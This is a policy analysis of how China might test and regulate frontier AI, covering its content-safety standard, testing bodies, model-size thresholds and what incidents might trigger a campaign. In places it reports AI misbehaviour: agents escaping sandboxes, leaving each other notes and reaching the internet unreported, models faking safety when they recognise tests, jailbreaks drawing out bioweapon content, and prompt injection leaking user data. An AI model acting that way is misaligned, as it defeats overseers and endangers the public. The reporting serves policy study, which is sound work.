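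A company tests its model for 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs and seven are harms to other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine or finance. The company writes questions likely to draw out a bad answer, samples from them and counts the results. It also samples its training data. The minimum figures are:

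| Check | Question bank or data | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | 90% clean |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | All data of each type | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | All data of each type | 10% | 98% clean |

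A model must answer certain questions about China's political system, history and heroes, among other topics, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. Under a separate rule, a company may not train on a website or dataset if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

A local official could rerun the output test without knowing how the model works. The result is a percentage, so superiors can compare firms and provinces. A company that scores 88% knows it needs two more points to pass, and can often get them by tightening a filter. But CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, thought it was unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions were, given how fast Chinese firms release new models.

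Reusing this test for weapons would be a mistake. A model can pass despite giving bad answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions and answering 15 of the 300 it should refuse. That tolerance is reasonable for rumours or insults, where one more does little harm, but a single complete answer about making a pathogen more transmissible could cause a disaster. The test also measures whether a model refuses to answer, and a model that refuses all 300 questions may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them.

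The standard is based on TC260's 2024 document on basic safety requirements, but AI Safety in China reports that the drafters dropped that document's passage on frontier risks and did not restore it in the final version. One of the 31 risks is a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, which could cover instructions for making weapons. So the CAC could probably ask for weapons questions in the refusal bank without a new standard, though this would only improve the test of refusals.

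### What a capability test involves

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers try to draw out the most a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. For cyberattacks, they might put the model in a copy of a company's network, give it hacking tools and many attempts, and see how far it gets. For biology, they might ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure that most novices get wrong. When the model fails, they improve the instructions and try again. If they can, they use a version without refusal training, since a refusal would hide the ability they are testing for. Specialists then judge how much the model adds to what an attacker could do with a search engine and a textbook.

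This work requires access that ordinary users do not have. Evaluators need a model's checkpoints (versions saved during training), records of its internal calculations and access to the systems that run it, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' (2026) account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. They also need to understand how safety training changed the model's abilities and whether the test questions leaked into its training data. A provincial internet office lacks both the access and the staff to do this.

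Inspectors could confirm a dangerous capability by finding it, but failing to find one may only mean that they did not test hard enough. Researchers at Fudan University found that more capable models were more prone to "evaluation faking", in which a model recognises a test and behaves more safely than it otherwise would. Results also depend on how hard testers push the model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). An inspector who asked that model only plain questions would have underestimated the risk.

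Inspectors would also have to keep tests for dangerous capabilities secret, a problem that campaigns on labels or rumours never had. The CAC publishes its lists of violations, but it could not safely circulate test questions on nerve agents along with the answers. The American government runs its most sensitive tests in secret for similar reasons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes how the nuclear security agency and national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. A Chinese equivalent would have to rely on a few specialists with security clearance.

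Those specialists produce a judgement, often a hedged one, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's inconclusive result on biological and chemical risks. A judgement like this is useful to a regulator deciding about one model, but it cannot be added up with others into a total.

### Who could do the testing

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable candidate. It trains large models, including the InternLM family, so its staff know from experience how they behave and fail. It also runs OpenCompass, an evaluation platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. At the 2026 conference, the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan for testing models and agents throughout their development.

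The same experience gives the laboratory a conflict of interest, because it would be inspecting the checkpoints and architectures of firms whose models compete with its own. Alibaba or DeepSeek might reasonably fear for their trade secrets, and an adverse finding against either would raise suspicion that the laboratory was trying to hurt a rival. Somebody else would also have to test the laboratory's own model, InternLM. These problems could be managed, for example by lending laboratory staff to a team run by the CAC, but there is no public sign of such an arrangement.

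CAICT has less experience building frontier models but more experience testing other developers' models. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 and released version 2.0 in February 2026, which added a frontier safety category covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest. CAICT's first results of 2026 were for agents on phones and other devices.

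CAICT's testing is closer to certification than to inspection. For its 2026 tests, it invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of the results it publishes. A firm that expects to do badly can presumably choose not to register. CAICT does have some experience turning technical tests into grades that officials could use. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, apparently on the security of their coding abilities. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. A campaign could use the same format, but the accuracy of the grades would depend on how well the testers elicited the models' capabilities.

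TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026, with Zhou as chair. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a centre that evaluates information security. These bodies have most of the skills that a cyber test would need, but the group writes standards and does not test models. At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The group's priorities for 2026 include agents, guardrails and data security, but none is specifically a test for dangerous capabilities.

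None of these bodies clearly has the power to make a company give it access. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has statutory authority to demand access to proprietary models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Asia Society calls this problem an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who can test models are not the officials who can compel companies. It also thinks that evaluators have not worked as closely inside Chinese laboratories as their American counterparts have inside American ones. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that includes many of these institutions, does no testing itself.

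This argument rests on a lack of public evidence, and Chinese authorities can arrange a good deal without announcing it. But the available testimony also supports it. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who has advised on AI legislation, said that China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government in time.

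### Whether a small team would be enough

The strongest counterargument to these difficulties is that there are very few frontier developers. More than 100 models were shown at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and Graylin and colleagues report that the number had fallen dramatically a year later. A few dozen specialists from Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, the police institute and a biosecurity laboratory could plausibly inspect every Chinese company near the frontier. These specialists lack the authority to demand access, but the CAC would supply it, since a developer that needs the CAC's approval for a filing would be reluctant to refuse its team.

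This reply is mostly right about testing, but it is a weaker argument for a campaign. Campaigns are usually good at getting hundreds of offices and platforms to act at once, which a small testing team does not need. The team would also have to exist before the campaign began. According to Asia Society, Chinese testing institutions do not appear to have built the relationships with cybersecurity and biosecurity bodies that would let them test models under controlled or classified conditions, and a campaign office is unlikely to build these in four months. Developers would also release new models soon after the team left, which it would not have tested.

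A campaign might still help start such a system. It could give outside testers their first access to unreleased models at several firms at once, under a deadline and with the leadership watching. A standing team could then take over the testing.

Inspectors could also check whether a developer had tested for dangerous capabilities. The national standard already takes a similar approach to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Companies must look for backdoors regularly, and an assessor checks that they have a method and have kept records. A missing test record is visible, countable, quick to correct and easy to attribute, so it would suit a campaign nearly as well as a missing label. But a firm can produce these records without learning much about its model. Checking for records would still be better than relying on researchers to come forward, if the CAC specified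 who must run the test and how much effort they must put into it.

### A 120-day action on the largest models

Suppose that the CAC announced a 120-day special action on every Chinese model that has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or was trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Officials could take both thresholds from the export-control list that MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed in October 2026, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

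Four Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold by 20 October 2026, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology that relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. They were Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. No released Chinese model had passed the operations threshold, since the largest training runs used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the required amount. The action would therefore begin with four models from three companies.

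The two measures differ so much because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on any given piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a main training run at

*operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text,*

where a token is a word or part of a word. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active ones. On this formula, the model would reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion tokens. A model of the same size that used all its parameters all the time would get there after about 7 trillion. A threshold for operations therefore undercounts the kind of model that compute-starved Chinese firms prefer to build.

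Size is a better guide to the Chinese frontier, but a threshold of 2 trillion parameters still misses models that an inspector would want to see. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had no models above it. The action would therefore not have covered Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights the company held back for a time over safety concerns. This gap may partly close as models grow. ChinaTalk expects these developers' next releases to exceed the threshold, and Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

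Firms could also avoid the thresholds. The simplest way is to build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer. A company could also keep a very large model for internal use and train a smaller one on its outputs, which would give the smaller model much of the same ability. To stay under the threshold for operations, it could report only the final training run and leave out earlier runs or later reinforcement learning. Inspectors can check the parameter count fairly easily once they have the weights, but they would need the company's logs to check the number of operations. The ministries' export draft also covers models that rank in the global top ten on public evaluations. That criterion would be harder to avoid by making a model smaller, but rankings often differ, and somebody would have to choose which one to use.

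Advance notice could make matters worse, because a developer that expected inspectors in two months might publish its weights first. According to ChinaTalk, the export proposal creates the same incentive by exempting technology that is already public. The regulator would do better to inspect this kind of target unannounced, or to freeze new releases on the first day.

If the inspectors did get in, the timetable would be tight but plausible. One team testing the four models in turn would have 30 days for each, with no time left for rectification. By comparison, a US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give American agencies up to 30 days for voluntary testing before release. Two teams working in parallel could finish in half the time, leaving 60 days for rectification.

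### What inspectors could still correct

Suppose the team finds that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, gives serious help with a biological weapon. Moonshot could add filters to its own service, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. The CAC could tell Chinese download sites to remove the weights and Chinese cloud companies to stop hosting the model. It could also require Moonshot to test its next model before release, which might be the most valuable result of the action.

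None of this would affect copies that people had already downloaded, and most users outside China have no reason to obey the CAC. Moonshot could publish a safer version, but anyone who wanted the dangerous one would keep it. The official report could truthfully record that the company had completed its rectification, even though everyone who had saved the old file still had the capability.

That gives inspectors good reason to concentrate on unreleased models, but some of the evidence about those models may be abroad. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips that firms reach through offshore partners, and that Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese inspectors cannot enter a data centre in Malaysia and ask for its records. They can question the developer's engineers in Beijing and order the developer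 to produce its logs, but they would have trouble checking whether the logs were complete.

Firms might also have their own reasons not to disclose where they trained their models. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American government issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a modest amount of computing power. A developer that gave inspectors a full account of its foreign computing could lose a supplier if the record leaked. Inspectors need that account to apply the 10^26 threshold, but they can test capabilities without it, because the test runs on the finished weights wherever the company trained them, as long as the company hands over the right version.

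## What would trigger a campaign on frontier AI

The CAC could probably get a testing team into every frontier developer in China, but someone senior would first have to want it to. The CAC could add dangerous capabilities to its yearly campaign plan without waiting for an event. But a serious campaign on them would also need biosecurity specialists, the police and probably the intelligence service, none of which take orders from the CAC, and it would put pressure on companies that the leadership wants to succeed. For both reasons, it would probably take an event, such as a serious incident, to trigger one.

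### Four conditions and two earlier cases

One plausible argument is that an event sets off a campaign only if four conditions hold:

- The top leadership pays attention, since only it can make several ministries drop other work.
- People inside China feel the harm, so officials risk more by waiting than by acting.
- Investigators can identify a culprit and make an example of them.
- Officials can order a remedy, such as closing a site or withdrawing a product.

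No Chinese authority has published such a test, so it has to be checked against what officials did after past shocks. Two cases from 2018 and 2019 are useful because one involved a new technology and a handful of people, and the other an old industry with thousands of firms.

On 25 November 2018, *MIT Technology Review* reported that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was trying to create gene-edited babies. He then announced that twin girls had already been born. The website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article praising the work as a breakthrough, then deleted it. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work. On 21 March 2019, an explosion at the Tianjiayi chemical plant in Xiangshui county, Jiangsu province, killed 78 people.

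| Official action | Time after the gene-editing news | Time after the Xiangshui explosion |
|---|---|---|
| First order from Beijing | 1 day: the health commission demands an investigation | 1 day: the State Council forms an investigation team |
| First sanction | 4 days: the science ministry suspends the work of those involved | 2 weeks: the city of Yancheng decides to close the chemical park |
| Official findings | 8 weeks | 8 months |
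| Convictions | 13 months: three people, including He, who gets three years in prison | 20 months: 53 people |
| Wider measures | 27 months: a new criminal offence takes effect | 8 months: a year of central supervision begins in Jiangsu; 12 months: a three-year national work-safety action begins |

The gene-editing case fits three of the conditions. Beijing paid attention at once, everybody knew who was responsible, and officials could stop him. The case fits the harm condition less well, because nobody had shown that the twins were injured. But officials felt disgraced, and an international summit on gene editing that opened in Hong Kong two days after the story broke made the disgrace worse. A public embarrassment with a Chinese culprit therefore seems able to substitute for physical harm, at least for starting an investigation.

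The authorities prosecuted three people and wrote new laws, but they did not launch a large public campaign across the country's laboratories and fertility clinics. This was probably because very few others were doing what He had done, so stopping him solved most of the immediate problem.

The Xiangshui explosion suggests a fifth condition, that many other sites might have the same fault. Jiangsu alone had more than 5,000 chemical companies, and a draft provincial plan in April 2019 proposed cutting them to fewer than 1,000 by 2022. The authorities already had safety rules and inspectors, and national inspectors had listed 13 problems at the Tianjiayi plant a year before it exploded, so the deaths mainly added attention. But Xiangshui alone cannot be credited with the national action of April 2020, because other accidents had happened in between, including a hotel collapse in Quanzhou that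 killed 29 people.

Frontier AI looks more like gene editing than the chemical industry, because only about a dozen developers could have the fault behind an incident. Even a serious incident might lead to an investigation, some arrests and new rules without a campaign. Open-weight models complicate this comparison because thousands of platforms, cloud providers and companies may run copies. Local offices would then have plenty to inspect, but they would be inspecting a model's users rather than the developer that released it.

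### What the state did after the AI incidents of 2026

The first AI alarm of the year concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. Chinese users adopted it very quickly, and several agencies reacted within weeks. According to Concordia AI, the industry ministry warned on 5 February, through its vulnerability database, that some versions were insecure. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make an agent leak its owner's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title plays on the popular phrase for running the program. That title phrase soon passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

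TC260 then drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, from installation to removal, and the AI Industry Alliance began security tests that focused on the cloud companies hosting it. Officials acted without waiting for a disaster, which counts against the view that Beijing acts only after people get hurt. But the response was limited to advice and testing, and Concordia AI reports no penalties. There was no obvious Chinese developer to blame, and much of the risk depended on how individual users set up the program.

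The CAC included agents in the campaign it launched at the end of April. The offending agents described in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) were chatbot characters with sexually explicit pictures, profiles or dialogue, which have little in common with a program that might hand over someone's files.

The July breach of Hugging Face was more alarming, but an American company had caused it. According to ChinaTalk's summary of investigations published on 26 August by OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on a test of hacking ability. The agents found ways out of their sandboxes (isolated test environments), left each other notes and eventually reached the open internet, without any of them alerting a human.

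Chinese state media covered the breach prominently. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, described it in neutral, technical language on 29 August and proposed no policy. On the social network Weibo, state-led accounts promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model for help. Xinhua wrote that the model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had "saved the day". According to ChinaTalk, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly after the attack, to work out what had happened, because American models refused to process the details.

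Some Chinese specialists took a less flattering lesson from it. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, pointed out that an agent can fail ten thousand times without getting tired and needs to succeed only once. He wanted hard limits on agents' running time, permissions and network access. Still, a story about dangerous American AI gives officials little reason to inspect Chinese laboratories. The Standard reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got around a sandbox in August, at the UK's AI Security Institute. There is no public sign that any Chinese regulator responded.

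Another finding about Moonshot came closer to showing a Chinese company at fault. In July the security company Mindgard got two Kimi models to bypass their safety restrictions and discuss biological weapons and assassinations, as Ghosh reported in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would have worked, so the finding shows that the safeguards were weak but not how dangerous the models were. Mindgard told Moonshot on 27 July and published a report on 12 September. A Bulgarian newspaper, 24 Chasa (2026), drawing on the BBC's reporting, says Moonshot asked Mindgard for more information only after the BBC had asked for comment. Moonshot then started an internal review. It welcomed outside testing and said that its models usually refused such requests in its own tests.

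Neither article mentions an official inquiry, nor does Mint's comparison of Chinese and American safeguards, which started from the review. The CAC could easily have identified the company and ordered it to make corrections. But the case seems to have lacked harm, and perhaps attention in China, since a foreign firm had found the fault and foreign media had publicised it.

Moonshot did act on hacking, announcing on 24 October that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of a new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from its training data and reinforcement learning exercises while trying to keep general coding skills. The government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier, but Moonshot must have changed its training before that. It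 may have heard about the plan early or worried about the consequences of its own release. Either way, developers that correct themselves like this make a campaign less likely.

By late November 2026, no campaign on frontier safeguards had become public. The police were running a campaign called "Clean Internet 2026", and that month they published ten cases involving AI. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a fake video of a glass bridge collapsing, false reports of rare earth smuggling and a man who had used AI to put himself in a police uniform. None of the cases concerned a model's ability to help an attacker.

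### How seriously Beijing takes frontier risk

Chinese leaders talked about frontier risk much more in 2026 than before. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with AI risks. He also said, in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, that AI must always remain under human control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS writes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

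On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was more specific, calling for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems outside, according to The Standard. Wang's warning came six days after the reports on the Hugging Face breach and described much the same behaviour. A headline in a Concordia AI briefing of 10 September says that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks from AI as well as loss of control.

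Two weeks later the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI security. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he called for quickly setting up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. According to The Standard, he named Anthropic's Mythos, whose release the company had restricted because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

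Wang's warning and Chen's essay would lead to very different campaigns. If leaders worry about models breaking out of tests, they have a reason to inspect Chinese developers. If they mainly worry about American models attacking Chinese power grids, the obvious campaign would make utilities, banks and ministries fix their own systems. Local officials could carry out that campaign, and it would be valuable, but it would do nothing about the models Chinese developers release.

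Observers disagree about how much the change in language means. Paul Triolo and Alvin Graylin attended the same conference in Shanghai and published their impressions in a report by Graylin and colleagues. Triolo thought Xi's remarks were groundbreaking. He noted that 安全 (safety or security) had usually meant public safety and social stability in China, and he saw signs that it was beginning to cover loss of control and weapons risks too. Graylin concluded that the authorities still cared mainly about information security and content control, which is how his contacts close to the regulators defined safety. He found that developers mostly treated safety as complying with government rules.

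Triolo and Graylin probably disagree partly because they were listening to different people. Triolo's evidence is mostly about laboratories, standards bodies and safety researchers, whose work has clearly grown. Graylin's is about regulators and companies, who would have to carry out a campaign. The CAC's published enforcement results for 2026 support Graylin, since they are almost entirely about content and registration. But Wang's statement counts against Graylin, because it came from the regulator itself several weeks after the conference.

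Other experts in DigiChina's collection read the speech more cautiously than Triolo but still found something new in it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She noted that safety used to come near the end of leaders' speeches, often in one brief phrase. She thought the change came as Chinese models approached the frontier, but left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish.

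Arcesati is not sure what Xi meant by "controllable" AI, which can mean AI that is under political control, secure against hackers or made in China. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" broadly to include preserving people's own judgement and power. She found no clear sign that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI systems with goals of their own. In a campaign, local offices would have to turn Xi's phrase into a list of violations. Without clearer instructions, they are likely to fall back on the kinds of control they already know how to enforce.

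Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argues that China will take meaningful action only once it sees AI safety as a domestic priority. According to ChinaTalk, he compares AI safety to Chinese climate policy a decade ago. Chinese cities had heavy smog then, so cutting coal use had benefits that residents and officials could notice. Frontier AI has so far caused no comparably visible problem.

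### An accident abroad, a cyberattack and a biological case

Whether the next incident triggers a campaign would depend as much on its form as on its severity. The ratings below are conjecture and assume an incident serious enough to lead the national news.

| Trigger | Harm inside China | Culprit within reach | Remedy officials could order | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident abroad | None, unless it spreads | No | Inspections and better cyber defence | Warnings and guidance |
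| Cyberattack in China using a Chinese open-weight model | Yes | The developer; perhaps the attacker | Repairs, takedowns, a freeze on releases | A campaign, mostly on cyber defence |
| Biological misuse | Severe, or narrowly avoided | Perhaps, after a long investigation | Tests of models and checks on laboratories | Arrests and new rules |
| Promise to Washington | None | Not needed | Whatever the promise specifies | Depends on how specific it is |

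The Fukushima nuclear accident suggests that an accident abroad could trigger a campaign, although the Hugging Face breach suggests otherwise. A tsunami struck the Japanese plant on 11 March 2011. Five days later, China's State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear power stations and ordered safety inspections of all existing stations and those under construction. No reactor in China had failed and no Chinese company was to blame, although frightened shoppers were soon buying up iodised salt. Approvals did not resume until October 2012.

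China's response to Fukushima shows that a foreign accident can set off a rapid inspection of a small, strategically important industry. This was easier than it would be for AI because people had feared radiation for decades, the government already had a nuclear safety regulator, and officials could easily withhold approvals they had not yet granted. Releasing model weights requires no comparable approval. An AI accident abroad would probably need to kill people or paralyse a city before Chinese leaders reacted as they did to Fukushima, and even then they could conclude that Chinese models were safer.

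A damaging cyberattack inside China, carried out with a Chinese open-weight model, would meet more of the conditions than any other trigger. Hospitals or banks might stop working, leaders would have to respond, and officials would know which company had released the model. It may also be the least far-fetched trigger. A joint American and British evaluation cited in a Lawfare article put Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier. According to the article, neither government is likely to be happy once everyone can download a very capable hacking model.

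Investigators might still struggle to prove which model the attackers had used. An attacker who runs the weights on private machines abroad may leave very few records, unlike one who rents a Chinese cloud service. If officials could not identify the model, they would have trouble punishing its developer, and the campaign would turn to the victims' weak security. In a set of invented scenarios about a powerful hacking model from Zhipu, ChinaTalk's team thought that China's state-owned companies might be hit first because their cybersecurity is notoriously poor.

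The same team could not decide whether Beijing would then crack down on the whole industry or just tighten licensing. Of the four members who gave their own odds, three thought a release limited at first to ministries and trusted companies was at least as likely as any other outcome, at 65%, 45% and 45%. The fourth thought the state would most likely keep the full model secret for its own use, also at 45%. These are guesses made before the Hugging Face reports came out, but they suggest a real possibility that the state would respond to a dangerous model by controlling access to it, without mounting a campaign. One team member noted that everyone with the expertise to brief the government has a stake in the AI race, so leaders might hear about the danger late or in softened form.

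A campaign could still include safeguards for developers. The CAC listed poor safety management of open-source models among its targets in April 2026, so officials would only have to specify what that means for models' hacking ability. But most local offices would spend their time checking passwords and outdated software, because that is what they would find in their own provinces.

A biological case would get the leadership's attention even faster, given China's experience with Covid-19, but it might be less likely to produce a campaign on AI. In an outbreak, officials would first have to contain the disease. Tracing it to a person could take months, and proving that a model had made a real difference would be harder, since the person might also have had training or textbooks. The model's role would be much clearer in a plot that the police stopped in time, because they might have the suspect's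 conversations with it.

If the trigger were a foiled plot to misuse AI in biology, the response would probably resemble the gene-editing case, with prosecutions followed by rules on testing. A campaign could easily concentrate on laboratories and suppliers of biological materials, because there are many more of them to inspect than AI developers. It might still reach the developers, because a foiled plot would give officials an example of criminal misuse. Graylin thinks Chinese officials are more open to proposals about stopping criminals from misusing AI in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks than to ones about AI escaping human control.

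### A promise made to Washington

A promise to the United States could start a campaign before anyone got hurt. Xi promised Trump on 1 December 2018 that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a single class. Chinese regulators announced the rule on 1 April 2019, and the police said they would check suspected producers, websites and parcels. The promise worked as a trigger partly because Xi named the substances and officials already knew how to control drugs.

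The AI talks have produced nothing so specific. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start them. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* said this promised to end a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper.

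After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments said they would meet again by November and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also said they were establishing the incident channel, which suggests that the channel was not yet working. On 19 November, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer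 China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The two sides set the next session for 27 November.

None of these known results obliges China to restrict a developer. Asia Society argues that this could continue even if both leaders are sincere, because without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through, their endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The exchange on testing might help build this capacity, since Chinese testers would need good methods before any campaign began.

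A promise made in these talks would also be fragile. He Lifeng runs economic policy and the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so either side could use AI safety to bargain over chips or tariffs. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, Beijing would have less reason to keep pressing its own companies on Washington's behalf.

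Chinese leaders would also need to avoid appearing to enforce American rules. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, an influential commentary channel under the state broadcaster, accused the United States of calling Chinese models safety threats because they were cheaper and more open. ChinaTalk's translation shows that the channel asked for a scientific definition of AI safety that both sides could accept, rather than rejecting the idea altogether. A campaign would need a definition as concrete as the list of fentanyl drugs. For example, both governments could agree to ban the release of weights for any model that passed a particular hacking test. They would have to agree on the test, and each would need a way to confirm that the other had run it.

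## What Beijing could use instead of a campaign

Even if an incident or a promise to Washington made Chinese leaders want stricter safeguards, they would not have to launch a campaign. On this view, campaigns are for problems with thousands of violators, and only a dozen or so developers are near the frontier. An official worried about a model can telephone the company, delay its paperwork or ask a state shareholder to object.

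This objection is hard to answer when officials already know which model worries them. It is weaker when they don't know, or when copies of the model have already spread. The available tools work at very different speeds, and outsiders would notice only some of them:

| Tool | Who acts | Authority | Speed | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summons | The CAC, its local offices or another regulator | Cybersecurity Law and other statutes | Hours or days | Public only if the regulator wants an example |
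| Delayed filing | The CAC and provincial internet offices | Generative AI measures | Immediate, and can last for months | Almost none |
| State shareholding | The state investor or the director it appoints | Company articles and shareholder agreements | Days or weeks | Almost none |
| Investment review | The state planner, with MOFCOM | Security review rules for foreign investment | Months | The decision is public |
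| Technology-export licence (proposed for AI) | MOFCOM and the science ministry | Foreign Trade Law | Probably days or weeks for each application | The rule is public, most decisions are not |
| Emergency powers | The State Council and local governments | Emergency Response Law | Hours | Usually high |
| Campaign | The CAC, alone or with other agencies | A notice that draws on existing rules | Weeks to start, months to run | High |

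### Quiet pressure on one developer

The Cybersecurity Law lets provincial and national authorities summon the head of a company when they find a serious security risk. Other regulators have similar powers, and a summons can work very quickly. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and two executives of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history. In the AI industry, the CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

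A summons works because the company knows what the regulator could do next. For a public chatbot, the obvious next step is to delay the filing, since the CAC can keep asking for more information. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC had stalled an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China, and linked the delay to the trade war. If the report is right, the CAC can hold a product back for reasons unrelated to how the model behaves, and without publishing a decision that anyone could challenge.

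State shareholdings are slower to set up, but they can give officials information before a release. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund that the CAC had helped to establish, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such a director could ask to see safety test results before the board approved a launch. An ordinary minority stake gives the state less influence. State-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025, but such investors normally cannot veto a model's release, and may want the company to release it quickly.

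Officials can also talk to the whole group at once. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), MOFCOM had been leading closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others since June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks probably gave the companies months of warning of the rules that followed.

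Quiet pressure depends on officials knowing where to apply it. A developer that has never tested its model for biological risks can't report them to a regulator who summons it. And if the CAC privately asks one company to wait, other developers learn little about what the CAC would have accepted.

### The reversal of the Manus sale

Meta's failed purchase of Manus is the clearest recent evidence that Beijing can stop a single AI company from doing something the company badly wants to do. Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. According to the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026), several ministries began investigating within two weeks.

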